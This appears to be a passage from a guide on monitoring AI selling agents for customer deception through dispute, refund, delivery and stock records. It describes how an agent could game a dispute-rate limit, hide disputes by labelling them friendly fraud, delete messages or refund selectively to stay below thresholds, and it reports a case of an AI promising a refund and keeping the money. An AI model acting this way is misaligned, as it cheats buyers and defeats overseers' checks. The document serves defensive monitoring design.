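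Simple comparisons can catch careless cases. Chargebacks911 allegedly answered more than 2,000 disputes with screenshots of pages for the brand Aehart, although the order data named other brands in nearly every case. Software that compared the product in the order with the product in the screenshot would have flagged almost all of these disputes.

An agent can also hide disputes from the operator by labelling them friendly fraud. According to the FTC, Chargebacks911's advertisements said that more than 80% of consumers who file chargebacks are committing friendly fraud. If an agent labelled disputes at that rate and reported only the rest, the operator would see fewer than one in five. The monitor should start from the processor's full list and check the agent's labels.

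### Customers who give up

The dispute record also looks better when customers are afraid to dispute a charge or don't realise they should. I Works allegedly sent buyers a printed warning that anyone who sought a chargeback would go on an internet "consumer blacklist" and that member merchants would refuse their orders.

Some sellers of fake antivirus software set up sham technical support to convince buyers that the product was real, according to the security researcher Brett Stone-Gross in Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money*. One seller paid $6,000 to $7,000 a month for it, which Stone-Gross says was far better than dealing with chargebacks and refunds. Fewer than 10% of customers started a chargeback, a share similar to that in the second set of records Krebs examined.

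An AI agent can reassure every customer individually at almost no cost. A good shop also tries to solve problems before they reach a bank, so friendly messages don't prove bad faith. To check whether the replies actually fix the problems, the monitor can sample complaints the agent marked as resolved and look for a refund, a replacement or a delivery in the records.

It can also compare disputes with complaints. If a shop's monthly disputes fall from 20 to 5 while complaints stay at 100, customers are no happier but have become less likely, or slower, to go to the bank. Any threat in the agent's messages would be a serious finding even if the dispute rate were zero.

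A survey reaches customers who never complained to anyone. In the earlier example, an agent deceives 20% of its buyers and half of those deceived notice. About 20 people in a random sample of 200 buyers could then report a problem, while the same 200 sales would produce about three disputes. Some customers won't reply, so the survey would have to go to more than 200 people. The monitor should choose the sample and send the questions itself, because an agent could leave out the customers it had cheated.

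Public reviews are a weaker source because a company can pay for praise. The FTC alleged that after hundreds or even thousands of buyers had criticised I Works' products online, the company hired people to post favourable articles about the products.

### Settling below the limit without a plan

The sellers in these cases allegedly acted knowingly, but an AI agent could end up with a similar record without planning to evade monitoring if its operator rewards profit and penalises only the loss of the payment account.

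Suppose an agent tests four delivery promises for a lamp that takes three weeks to arrive. The operator's software keeps whichever promise sells the most lamps while keeping the dispute rate below 1%. The figures are invented.

| Promised delivery | Monthly sales | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks (true) | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Two weeks | 1,150 | 0.6% |
| One week | 1,300 | 0.9% |
| Tomorrow | 1,500 | 2.1% |

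The software chooses "one week". Nobody asked it for a false promise, but it doesn't compare the promise with the actual delivery time. If the operator lowers the limit to 0.7%, the software chooses "two weeks", which is also false. The true promise sells the least, so the software would choose it only if the limit were 0.6% or lower, which would rule out all the others.

Experiments support the first part of this argument, that pressure to succeed commercially can lead agents to deceive without being told to. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) shows that training language models to succeed in competitive markets can make them misaligned as a side effect. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents in simulations and warns that the same could happen when companies train agents to maximise financial gain.

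But deception doesn't always win business. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work had deception rates above 84% before any learning from experience. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more heavily deceptive, but win rates stayed below 12%. An operator that keeps only the tactics that make sales would discard such lies. If it also discards tactics that cause disputes, the remaining lies will tend to be profitable ones that buyers don't notice.

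These experiments didn't test a limit on disputes, so the claim that agents will keep their disputes just below such a limit is still a prediction. Andon tentatively suggests that what one model refuses to do depends on how easily others could detect it. If that's right, the prediction is more likely to be true.

A dispute rate that is too steady would be a warning sign. Suppose a shop has 10,000 sales a month and a true dispute rate of 0.9%. It should average 90 disputes a month, and the monthly total should often fall below 80 or rise above 100 by chance. The probability that the total stays between 85 and 99 for twelve months in a row is about 1 in 1,000. A total that steady suggests that something in the business is reacting to the number of disputes.

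An honest operator might also react as its dispute total approaches a limit, perhaps by changing couriers, so the monitor has to check what changed. Faster deliveries or corrected listings would address the cause of the disputes, but a sudden increase in refunds near the end of each month, with the same false promise still on the page, would only lower the count.

The agent's logs may help show whether it planned to keep disputes low while deceiving customers or drifted into doing so because of what the operator rewards. If its reasoning mentions the dispute limit and then discusses which customers to refund, it is managing the rate deliberately. If the logs contain only sales tests, the reward is the more likely cause, though the agent could still have a plan that it didn't state. Changing the reward may be enough to correct drift. An agent that deliberately manages its dispute rate may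 also distort any measure that replaces that rate, so the operator should take control of its refunds and replies until someone has examined its past decisions.

### Refunding everyone who complains

The hardest case is an agent that deceives customers but promptly refunds anyone who objects. For example, two agents might each make 1,000 sales of a $40 lamp and deceive 200 buyers, half of whom notice. The first refuses all refunds, so nine buyers recover their money through their banks. The second refunds all 60 buyers who complain, including everyone who would otherwise have disputed the charge.

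| | Refuses refunds | Refunds every complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived buyers | 200 | 200 |
| Deceived buyers who get their money back | 9 | 60 |
| Deceived buyers left out of pocket | 191 | 140 |
| Dispute rate | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Refund rate | 0% | 6% |

Customers are better off with the second agent, and it would be a mistake to treat its refunds as misconduct, because penalising them would encourage the agent to refuse people who are owed money. But its dispute rate has fallen to that of an honest shop, while the number of deceived buyers who don't get their money back has fallen by only about a quarter. The agent still keeps $5,600 from the other 140, most of whom don't know that anything is wrong.

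A refund may also cover only part of the loss. One customer paid $118.80 for PC Vark's software, and its call centre then persuaded the customer to spend more than $700 on further services. Paddle refunded the $118.80, the only payment it had processed, according to the FTC. The sale would have looked settled in Paddle's records, although the customer had recovered less than 15% of the money.

The second agent's refunds and disputes total 6.5%, which is high enough to attract attention, although a shop with a generous returns policy could have the same total. The buyers' reasons help to distinguish deception from a generous policy, for example if 30 of them say that the lamp isn't brass.

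The monitor can then check whether the agent corrected the listing. An honest shop might sell a few more lamps before it notices the problem, but it would correct the description once several buyers had reported the same error. If the agent pays the thirtieth refund and still leaves the word "brass" on the page, it is treating refunds as a cost of making the false claim. The operator should correct the listing and offer refunds to everyone who bought the lamp under the old description, including those who never complained.

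## What can a monitor do with evidence that comes late?

A dispute arrives too late to protect the buyer who filed it, but it can help the monitor find other buyers the same agent deceived. The monitor can also compare the agent's promises with payment and delivery records, which may reveal a problem weeks before the first dispute. Meanwhile, the processor can hold back part of the shop's revenue so that money remains for refunds.

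### Data access the agent cannot change

The monitor should take data on disputes, refunds and fraud reports directly from the processor, using the kind of restricted key described earlier. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that the operator chooses "none", "read" or "write" access for each kind of data. The monitor doesn't need "write" access, and without it a fault in the monitor's software can't alter the shop's records.

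Limiting the agent's access is just as important. Stripe's standard secret key lets its holder do anything in the account, including issue refunds and pay out money. According to Stripe's *API keys*, an operator can instead give the agent a restricted key tagged as belonging to an AI agent. By default, a designated person must then approve refunds, payouts and some other actions before they happen. Stripe also logs each key's requests, including failed ones, so the monitor can see what the agent attempted.

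These limits work only if the agent can't remove them. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that by default only administrators can create or edit approval rules, and that an operator can require a second person to approve any change to them. So the agent should never have an administrator's login. It also shouldn't control the email address that receives dispute notices and password resets, which an operator can easily overlook when the agent's job is to answer the shop's email.

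### How soon each notice arrives

Processors pass on several kinds of notice, and the monitor should receive all of them. Adyen's *Dispute flow* lists most of those below.

| Notice | When it arrives |
|---|---|
| Pre-dispute alert | Soon after the issuer hears from the buyer, if the merchant subscribes |
| Fraud report | Sometimes days before the dispute, sometimes after it |
| Inquiry | Before a possible chargeback, on networks that use inquiries |
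| Chargeback notice | When the issuer starts the chargeback, sometimes days before the money leaves |
| Issuer's comments | During the chargeback or pre-arbitration |

Mastercard sells pre-dispute alerts through a service called Ethoca. Mastercard's *Ethoca Alerts for Merchants Support and Frequently Asked Questions* says the alerts arrive in real time, distinguishes confirmed fraud from customer disputes, and advises merchants to give a final answer within 24 hours. Ethoca claims that with its alerts, merchants learn of a dispute within days, hours or even minutes, instead of three to six weeks.

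An alert can save only the time the banks take to notify the merchant, because the buyer still has to notice the problem and contact the bank. In the earlier timeline for the missing lamp, the buyer went to the bank on day 27 and the merchant heard on day 32, so an alert would have saved at most five days.

If the agent answers these alerts, the monitor should check its answers against the payment and delivery records. The agent could mark a complaint as resolved without paying the refund, because Mastercard accepts "resolved" as an outcome and the issuer receives the first final answer the merchant submits.

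Fraud reports give less dependable warning, although WooCommerce's *Early fraud warnings* says they may arrive days before a dispute. Stripe advises that refunding a flagged payment is most worthwhile if the charge is no more than the dispute fee, and probably isn't worthwhile if it exceeds the fee by more than 35%. With a $15 fee, a merchant following this advice wouldn't automatically refund a $40 lamp. But the advice concerns the merchant's costs. A buyer who paid a hidden charge should get the money back even if refunding it costs the merchant more.

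### Tracing a dispute to the agent's messages

Once a dispute arrives, a reviewer can follow it back to what the agent said and did:

1. Find the original payment. A sample notice in DockMaster's *Chargeback Process* has one reference number for the dispute and another for the payment.
2. Find the order. This is easy if the shop stores its order number with each payment.
3. Collect the listing as it stood at the time of sale, every message to the buyer, and the agent's log for that order.
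4. Get delivery, stock and refund records from their original sources, such as the courier and the processor.
5. Compare each promise with what happened, and check what the agent knew when it made the promise.

For the missing lamp, the comparison might look like this:

| Day | What the agent told the buyer | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lamp is in stock | The stock file had shown zero for two days |
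| 10 | The courier collected it yesterday | The courier never scanned a parcel |
| 17 | There is a delay at the depot | Nobody had ordered more lamps from a supplier |

The first statement could be an honest mistake if the agent hadn't seen the stock file, but a mistake is much less likely if the log shows that it opened the file an hour before the sale. The agent's message on day 10 is harder to excuse, unless a supplier or another agent had told it the lamp was on its way.

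The reviewer should record who or what caused the problem: the agent, the operator's instructions, a supplier, the courier or the buyer. Some cases will remain unclear, and the reviewer should say so rather than guess. The buyer may deserve a refund even if the agent acted honestly.

The disputed amount can help with the tracing. Stripe notes that a buyer may dispute only one damaged item in a larger order. If a dispute combines several subscription payments, the reviewer has to look at all of that customer's charges.

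Tracing is possible only if the records still exist. By Ant's figures, more than a third of fraud chargebacks arrive over 30 days after the sale, so a shop that deletes its agent's logs after 30 days would lose the evidence for many of them. For a lamp due within a week, the usual 120-day limit ends about 127 days after payment, but logs for pre-orders may need to be kept for up to 540 days. The operator should store the logs where the agent can't edit them.

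### Finding similar sales that nobody disputed

A monitor can use one confirmed case to find many others. A brochure from Ethoca (2021) describes merchants responding to an alert by searching for linked transactions, to find other purchases by the same criminal. A monitor can instead search for other sales affected by the same false statement.

Suppose the reviewer finds that the lamps ran out on 8 March but the listing showed them as in stock until 20 March. In that period, the shop sold 300 lamps. Courier records show that 40 buyers eventually received one. Of the 260 who didn't, only six have opened a dispute.

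The operator can refund the other 254 without waiting for them to complain, at a cost of $10,160. Stripe doesn't allow a separate refund while a dispute is open, so the operator should accept the remaining six disputes. The 40 buyers whose lamps came late should also hear what happened, since some may have bought another lamp in the meantime.

This search counts deceptive sales directly, so the monitor doesn't have to guess how many buyers noticed the deception or complained to their bank. But it finds only the kind of deception the monitor searches for. The shop made another 3,700 sales in March, and the agent may have misled those buyers in other ways.

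Reviewing a random sample of the remaining sales gives a rough limit on how many other deceptive sales there could be. If the reviewer checks 60 of the 3,700 sales and finds nothing wrong, the share of deceptive sales is probably below 5% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which could still mean about 180 sales. The limit covers only deception that a reviewer would recognise from the records, so it wouldn't rule out, for example, a false claim that a lamp is made of brass.

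### Checks that need no waiting

The monitor can compare records before a dispute arises. In the case of the missing lamp, any one of three simple comparisons would have revealed the problem earlier.

| Check | Day the problem becomes visible |
|---|---|
| Lamps sold against lamps in stock | 0 |
| Orders against the courier's scans | 7 at the latest |
| Complaints against replies and outcomes | 10 |
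| Dispute notice, for comparison | 32 |

The monitor can compare sales with stock. A shop that starts the month with 20 lamps, buys 150 and sells 300 is at least 130 lamps short. The shortfall is acceptable if the listing clearly says the lamp is a pre-order. For deliveries, the monitor should get the first scan of each parcel from the courier's system, because an agent can print a label or quote a tracking number without sending anything.

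The monitor can check complaints in a similar way, by listing those that have gone unanswered for several days and looking at what followed each answer to the others. A reply such as "We're looking into it" shouldn't close a complaint. The monitor needs its own copy of incoming messages, because the agent could otherwise delete some to keep them out of the count.

Claude Opus 4.6 promised Bonnie a $3.50 refund and kept the money. A monitor would catch an agent doing this by comparing promised refunds with refunds paid. Software reads the agent's outgoing messages and records the buyer, amount and date of each promised refund. It then flags any promise with no matching refund in the payment processor's records.

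A monitor could take its deadline for checking on a promised refund from US credit card rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gives sellers seven business days to send a refund to the issuer after accepting a return or forgiving the charge, and the issuer another three to credit the buyer. If an agent promises a refund on a Monday, the seller's deadline is Wednesday of the following week.

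The monitor can ask about a missing refund after a day and investigate fully after seven business days. A dispute would take longer because, according to Quavo's *Credit Not Processed 13.6*, an issuer must wait 15 days from the date on the buyer's refund receipt before disputing an unpaid refund under Visa condition 13.6. A chat message might not count as a receipt, in which case the buyer would need other grounds for a dispute.

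An unpaid refund isn't proof that the agent lied, because it may have needed permission to pay. Stripe's approval records help to explain what happened:

| What the records show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No refund request from the agent | The agent forgot or never intended to pay |
| A request that expired after 14 days | Nobody reviewed it |
| A request that a person refused | The agent promised money it wasn't allowed to pay |
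| An approved request that failed | A technical fault |

If there was no refund request and the agent's reasoning includes "every dollar counts", the reviewer has strong evidence of deception. If the request expired, the operator is largely at fault, although an honest agent should have told the buyer about the delay. Operators should review refund requests well before they expire, because the 14-day expiry period is longer than the seven business days that sellers have.

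With the invented figures used earlier, a monitor would need about 7,000 matured sales to detect this behaviour from the dispute rate. The refund check can detect it after one sale, because it doesn't depend on whether Bonnie calls her bank. Its main weakness is that the agent could avoid making clear promises. "We'll make this right" has no amount or date, so the monitor should track the original refund request as well as the promise.

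These comparisons also miss false statements that the shop's records can't disprove, such as a claim that a shirt is organic. To check a claim like that, the monitor has to look at the supplier's documents, or buy a shirt and have it tested.

### Holding money until disputes arrive

Some deception will escape the early checks, and the operator may have spent the money by the time disputes arrive. To reduce this risk, the processor can keep a rolling reserve, holding back a fixed share of each day's sales and releasing it after a set number of days.

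According to PayPal's *Rolling reserves*, the share held at Braintree, PayPal's payment processor, typically ranges from 1% to 20%, with a default of 5%. The holding period is 30, 60, 90 or 120 days, with a default of 60. Stripe's *Reserves* gives an example of 25% held for 30 days.

Suppose the lamp shop makes 100 sales a day at $40 each, for a total of $4,000. Under Braintree's default terms, the processor holds back $200 a day. After 60 days, the reserve reaches $12,000 and stays there, because each day's release equals the new amount held.

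Now suppose the agent stops shipping for 30 days, and the shop then closes with no money left. It has taken $120,000 from 3,000 buyers. If 34% of them dispute the charge, the same rate as in the invented figures for missing lamps, the chargebacks come to about $41,000. The table compares four possible reserves, assuming that the processor stops releasing money when the shop closes.

| Reserve | Amount held | Share of chargebacks covered | Yearly cost of borrowing that amount at 10% |
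|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for 60 days | $12,000 | 29% | $1,200 |
| 25% for 30 days | $30,000 | 73% | $3,000 |
| 20% for 60 days | $48,000 | All | $4,800 |
| 10% for 120 days | $48,000 | All | $4,800 |

Even $48,000 would repay only 40% of what all the buyers lost. A reserve that covers the expected chargebacks protects the processor well, but it may leave nothing for buyers who never file a dispute.

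The holding period matters if the processor doesn't notice the problem in time to stop the releases. On the invented maturity curve for delivery disputes, 60% of disputes are still to come after 30 days, 25% after 60 days and 1% after 120 days. Holding 10% for 120 days is therefore safer than holding 20% for 60 days, although both tie up $48,000.

A 10% reserve is also easier on an honest operator than a 20% reserve. Suppose the shop keeps 10% of its sales as profit, or $400 a day. A 10% reserve takes an amount equal to all its profit for the first 120 days. A 20% reserve takes $800 a day for 60 days, so the operator needs another $24,000 from elsewhere to keep buying stock. The yearly borrowing cost of $4,800 is only about 3% of the shop's annual profit, but a new shop may be unable to borrow at 10% interest, or at all.

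Stripe recognises this problem in *Set reserves on your connected accounts*, its guide for platforms that handle payments for other sellers. For a business with small margins, it suggests replacing a reserve of 30% for 30 days with 20% for 45 days or 40% for 10 days. If sales are steady, the first alternative holds back as much money as the original, and the second holds back less than half as much. But 10 days would be too short for the lamp shop, because only 5% of its delivery disputes would have arrived by then.

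Delaying payouts until delivery could work better. Stripe lets these platforms hold money from a sale for up to 180 days and release it manually. If the platform held the full price of each lamp until the courier confirmed delivery, an honest shop with a seven-day delivery time would have about $28,000 on hold. If the agent shipped nothing for 30 days, all $120,000 would still be available for refunds. This wouldn't help a buyer whose lamp arrived but wasn't brass, so the platform might still want a small reserve after delivery.

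A reserve works best if it starts before anything goes wrong. If Braintree raises the reserve percentage, the new rate applies only to money withheld after the change. Stripe can also move part of an existing balance into a reserve, but that won't recover money already paid out. A processor could start with a larger reserve for a new agent and reduce it as the first cohorts mature. The operator can also protect itself by requiring a person to approve any payout the agent requests.

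### When to limit or suspend an agent

The response should depend on the strength of the evidence and how much harm could occur while someone checks it.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A high dispute count or one unexplained missing refund | Read a sample of conversations and trace the affected orders |
| Several unexplained cases involving one product or promise | Pause that product and require approval for related messages |
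| Confirmed deception in some sales | Refund the affected buyers, limit new sales and review the agent's other products |
| Widespread deception, or attempts to hide it | Suspend the agent and have a person take over |

Pausing one product often makes more sense than suspending the whole shop. Suppose a payment processor's test has raised an alarm, and a proper review will take two days. If the agent is deceptive, it deceives 20 buyers a day over a $40 lamp, costing them $800. If it is honest, suspending the shop costs $400 a day in lost profit. Suppose also that the suspected product accounts for 80% of any harm but only a quarter of an honest shop's profit.

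The best response depends on how often alarms are right. In the earlier example, alarms were right 45% of the time when 1 agent in 100 was deceptive, and about 7% of the time when 1 in 1,000 was. The table gives the expected cost over the two days, adding the buyers' losses to an honest shop's lost profit.

| Response during the review | 45% of alarms are right | 7% of alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
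| Keep selling everything | $720 | $112 |
| Pause the suspected product | $254 | $208 |
| Suspend all sales | $440 | $744 |

Pausing the product is the cheapest choice when 45% of alarms are correct. When 7% are correct, letting the shop keep selling during the review is better. These calculations count a dollar lost by a deceived buyer the same as a dollar of lost profit. A monitor could reasonably give the buyer's loss more weight, because the operator chose to use the agent and can earn money from it, while the buyer had no say in that choice.

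Some tools for limiting sales already exist. Stripe's approval rules can apply once the number of requests in a set period passes a threshold, so an operator could let the agent create 50 payments a day and review any beyond that. For orders placed by shopping agents, Stripe's *Manage your agentic commerce integration* describes an automatic check that lets the seller's software approve or decline each purchase. The monitor could use this check to block orders for lamps that aren't in stock. If the software doesn't reply within four seconds, Stripe declines the payment, so a fault in the monitor could also stop honest sales.

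Suspension should stop new sales, but someone still has to serve existing customers by sending the lamps that are in stock, answering messages and paying refunds. The operator could also keep the shop open by switching to a human or a different agent.

A processor's response can be much harsher. Under Stripe's *Unacceptable Risk Policy*, last updated in July 2026, the company may stop new charges, pause payouts, refund cardholders and begin closing the account. It typically pauses payouts for 120 days, then reviews whether to release the remaining money, keep holding it or cancel the payout. Losing access to its entire balance for four months could put an honest shop out of business, and a listing as a terminated merchant would last five years, so a statistical alarm alone shouldn't lead to either.

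Stripe allows appeals in some cases. The operator should write the appeal personally, because an agent under investigation could use it to mislead the processor. Griefer, the president of the payment company Maverick Payments, similarly argues in *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* (2026) that agents can gather evidence and match records, but a person should approve the final decision on a valuable chargeback.

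Before lifting a limit, the monitor needs evidence that the problem that caused it is gone. TabaPay requires merchants in a monitoring programme to provide a written plan with a date for each corrective step. For a selling agent, those steps might include new instructions and a test that repeats the same refund request many times.

Disputes from sales made before the correction will keep arriving for months, so the monitor should judge the agent only on sales made after the correction. Otherwise, it might suspend the agent again for something the operator has already fixed. The monitor can find out much sooner whether the correction worked by matching new refund promises with payments.

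### Who holds the data, and customers' privacy

The operator usually holds most of the evidence for these checks. However, the developer, which may keep some conversations, and the processor, which sees many merchants' payments, are better placed to notice a problem that affects many shops. The three can share useful evidence without sharing everything. An operator could send the developer the model version, the relevant messages, the type of deception and the reviewer's conclusion, with names, addresses and card details removed. The developer could then look for the same fault elsewhere. The processor could tell the operator how its disputes compare with those of similar shops without naming the other merchants.

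Even with names removed, a message about a funeral or a medical product can identify a customer or reveal something private. The reviewer should remove such details if they aren't needed to understand the deception, and the operator should tell customers how it monitors their conversations.

Most checks don't require a person to read every message. Software can check a promised $3.50 refund against payment records and show a reviewer only the conversations where the payment is missing. Reviewers still need to read a random sample of conversations to catch deception the software misses, but the sample can be small.

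Keeping logs longer helps with late disputes but increases the damage if someone steals the logs. An operator could delete personal details from most lamp orders shortly after the dispute deadline, but keep those from pre-orders and unresolved cases longer. It can keep the anonymous totals for future comparisons.

### Using confirmed cases to build earlier warnings

A monitor can use confirmed fraud cases to test whether an early warning system works. It runs the system on each case using only the information available on the day of the sale. If the test includes the later complaint or dispute, the system will appear much better than it is.

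Suppose the system flags 45 of 50 confirmed deceptive sales. Its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The monitor also needs to test the system on sales that a reviewer has found to be honest, because a system that flagged every sale would catch all 50.

With enough reviewed sales, a monitor can train a model to recognise deceptive ones. It should use the reviewers' conclusions as labels and leave unreviewed sales unlabelled, because neither a dispute nor the lack of one reliably shows whether a sale was deceptive.

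Even confirmed cases can give a distorted picture of fraud if they all come from disputes. They will include many missing lamps and few false claims about organic cotton, so a model trained on them will mainly learn to detect missing goods. Adding cases from random reviews, test purchases and searches of undisputed sales would give the model a wider range of examples.

A small shop may have only a few confirmed cases, which are more useful for testing than for training. A developer could combine cases from many shops, but should keep those from some shops and from later months out of the training data. Testing on these excluded cases would show whether the system recognises deception in general or has just learned the habits of a few shops.

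Stripe's *Review payments* sorts payments into five levels, with the chance of a fraud warning or dispute ranging from 15% to 72%. A monitor could rate its warnings on similar levels and check the ratings against later reviews. If only 20 of 100 warnings rated at 60% turn out to be right, the ratings are too high.

Predicting disputes is a different task from detecting deception. A selling agent could also misuse dispute-prediction scores by refunding only the customers most likely to go to their bank, so it shouldn't see them.

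Early warning systems also become outdated when agents change their behaviour. Solozobov discusses a common way to estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence, without waiting for outcomes. This method typically overestimates accuracy when the relationship between the data and the outcome changes. A system that learned to spot false stock claims could be just as confident about an agent that has started hiding monthly charges. The monitor should keep reviewing a small random sample of sales after the system is in use, including sales the system rates as safe.
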